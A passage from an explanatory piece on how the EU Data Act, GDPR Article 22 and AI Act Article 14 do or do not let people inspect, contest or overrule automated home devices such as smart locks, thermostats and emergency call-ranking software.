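None of the three EU laws most relevant to the subject includes a general right to overrule a household device. The Data Act gives people access to information, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts certain decisions about them, and the AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems.

Since 12 September 2025, the Data Act has let users of a connected product get the data it generates and have them passed to another company, such as an independent repair shop. Products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give users direct access to the data, where relevant and technically feasible. These rules help with the tests of inspection and exit, because the couple could obtain the lock's records and take them to a competitor.

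However, the Act doesn't require the lock to accept commands from the competitor's app or give anyone an override. Garden Patch's *Kolpondinos (2026) Technology Paternalism* quotes Kolpondinos on the Act's provisions for switching services, but those cover cloud computing and similar services, not door locks. The Act also leaves out much of what happens at home. The oven with a purely mechanical timer produces no data to share. Small manufacturers, broadly those with fewer than 50 employees and no more than 10 million euros in turnover or assets, are mostly exempt, so a start-up's lock may not be covered. The software's inferences from the data are generally not covered either, so the woman with flu could get the hall sensor's readings but perhaps not the inference that her house was empty. The Act defines the "user" as the person who owns or rents the product or receives its service, which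 may exclude her if only her partner signed the contract.

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 25 May 2018, comes closer to giving people the last word. It gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows such decisions if a contract requires them, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law permits them with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

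Suppose the landlord's software automatically blocks tenants' codes when the rent is late. Losing access to one's home is surely significant, so Article 22 should apply. It would hardly apply to a lamp that dims too early, a fridge that orders the wrong milk, or a robot vacuum cleaner that starts during a phone call. A thermostat's decision to cool an ordinary living room is probably not significant enough either, though it might be for someone whom the cold could put in hospital. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household uses of data. If a tenant's partner writes a rule that blocks her code after midnight, Article 22 gives her no claim against him.

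The AI Act has the most promising wording. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as those used in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

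Thermostats, lamps, fridges, vacuum cleaners and voice assistants are normally not high-risk, so Article 14 does not cover them. Cars mostly fall under their own safety rules. The article may cover some systems that affect the home, such as AI used as a safety component in the electricity supply and software that ranks emergency calls. Even then, the Act gives the power to intervene to whoever oversees the system. If call-ranking software wrongly puts a fall alarm last, a dispatcher at the call centre must be able to move it up, but the person who fell can only press the alarm button again.
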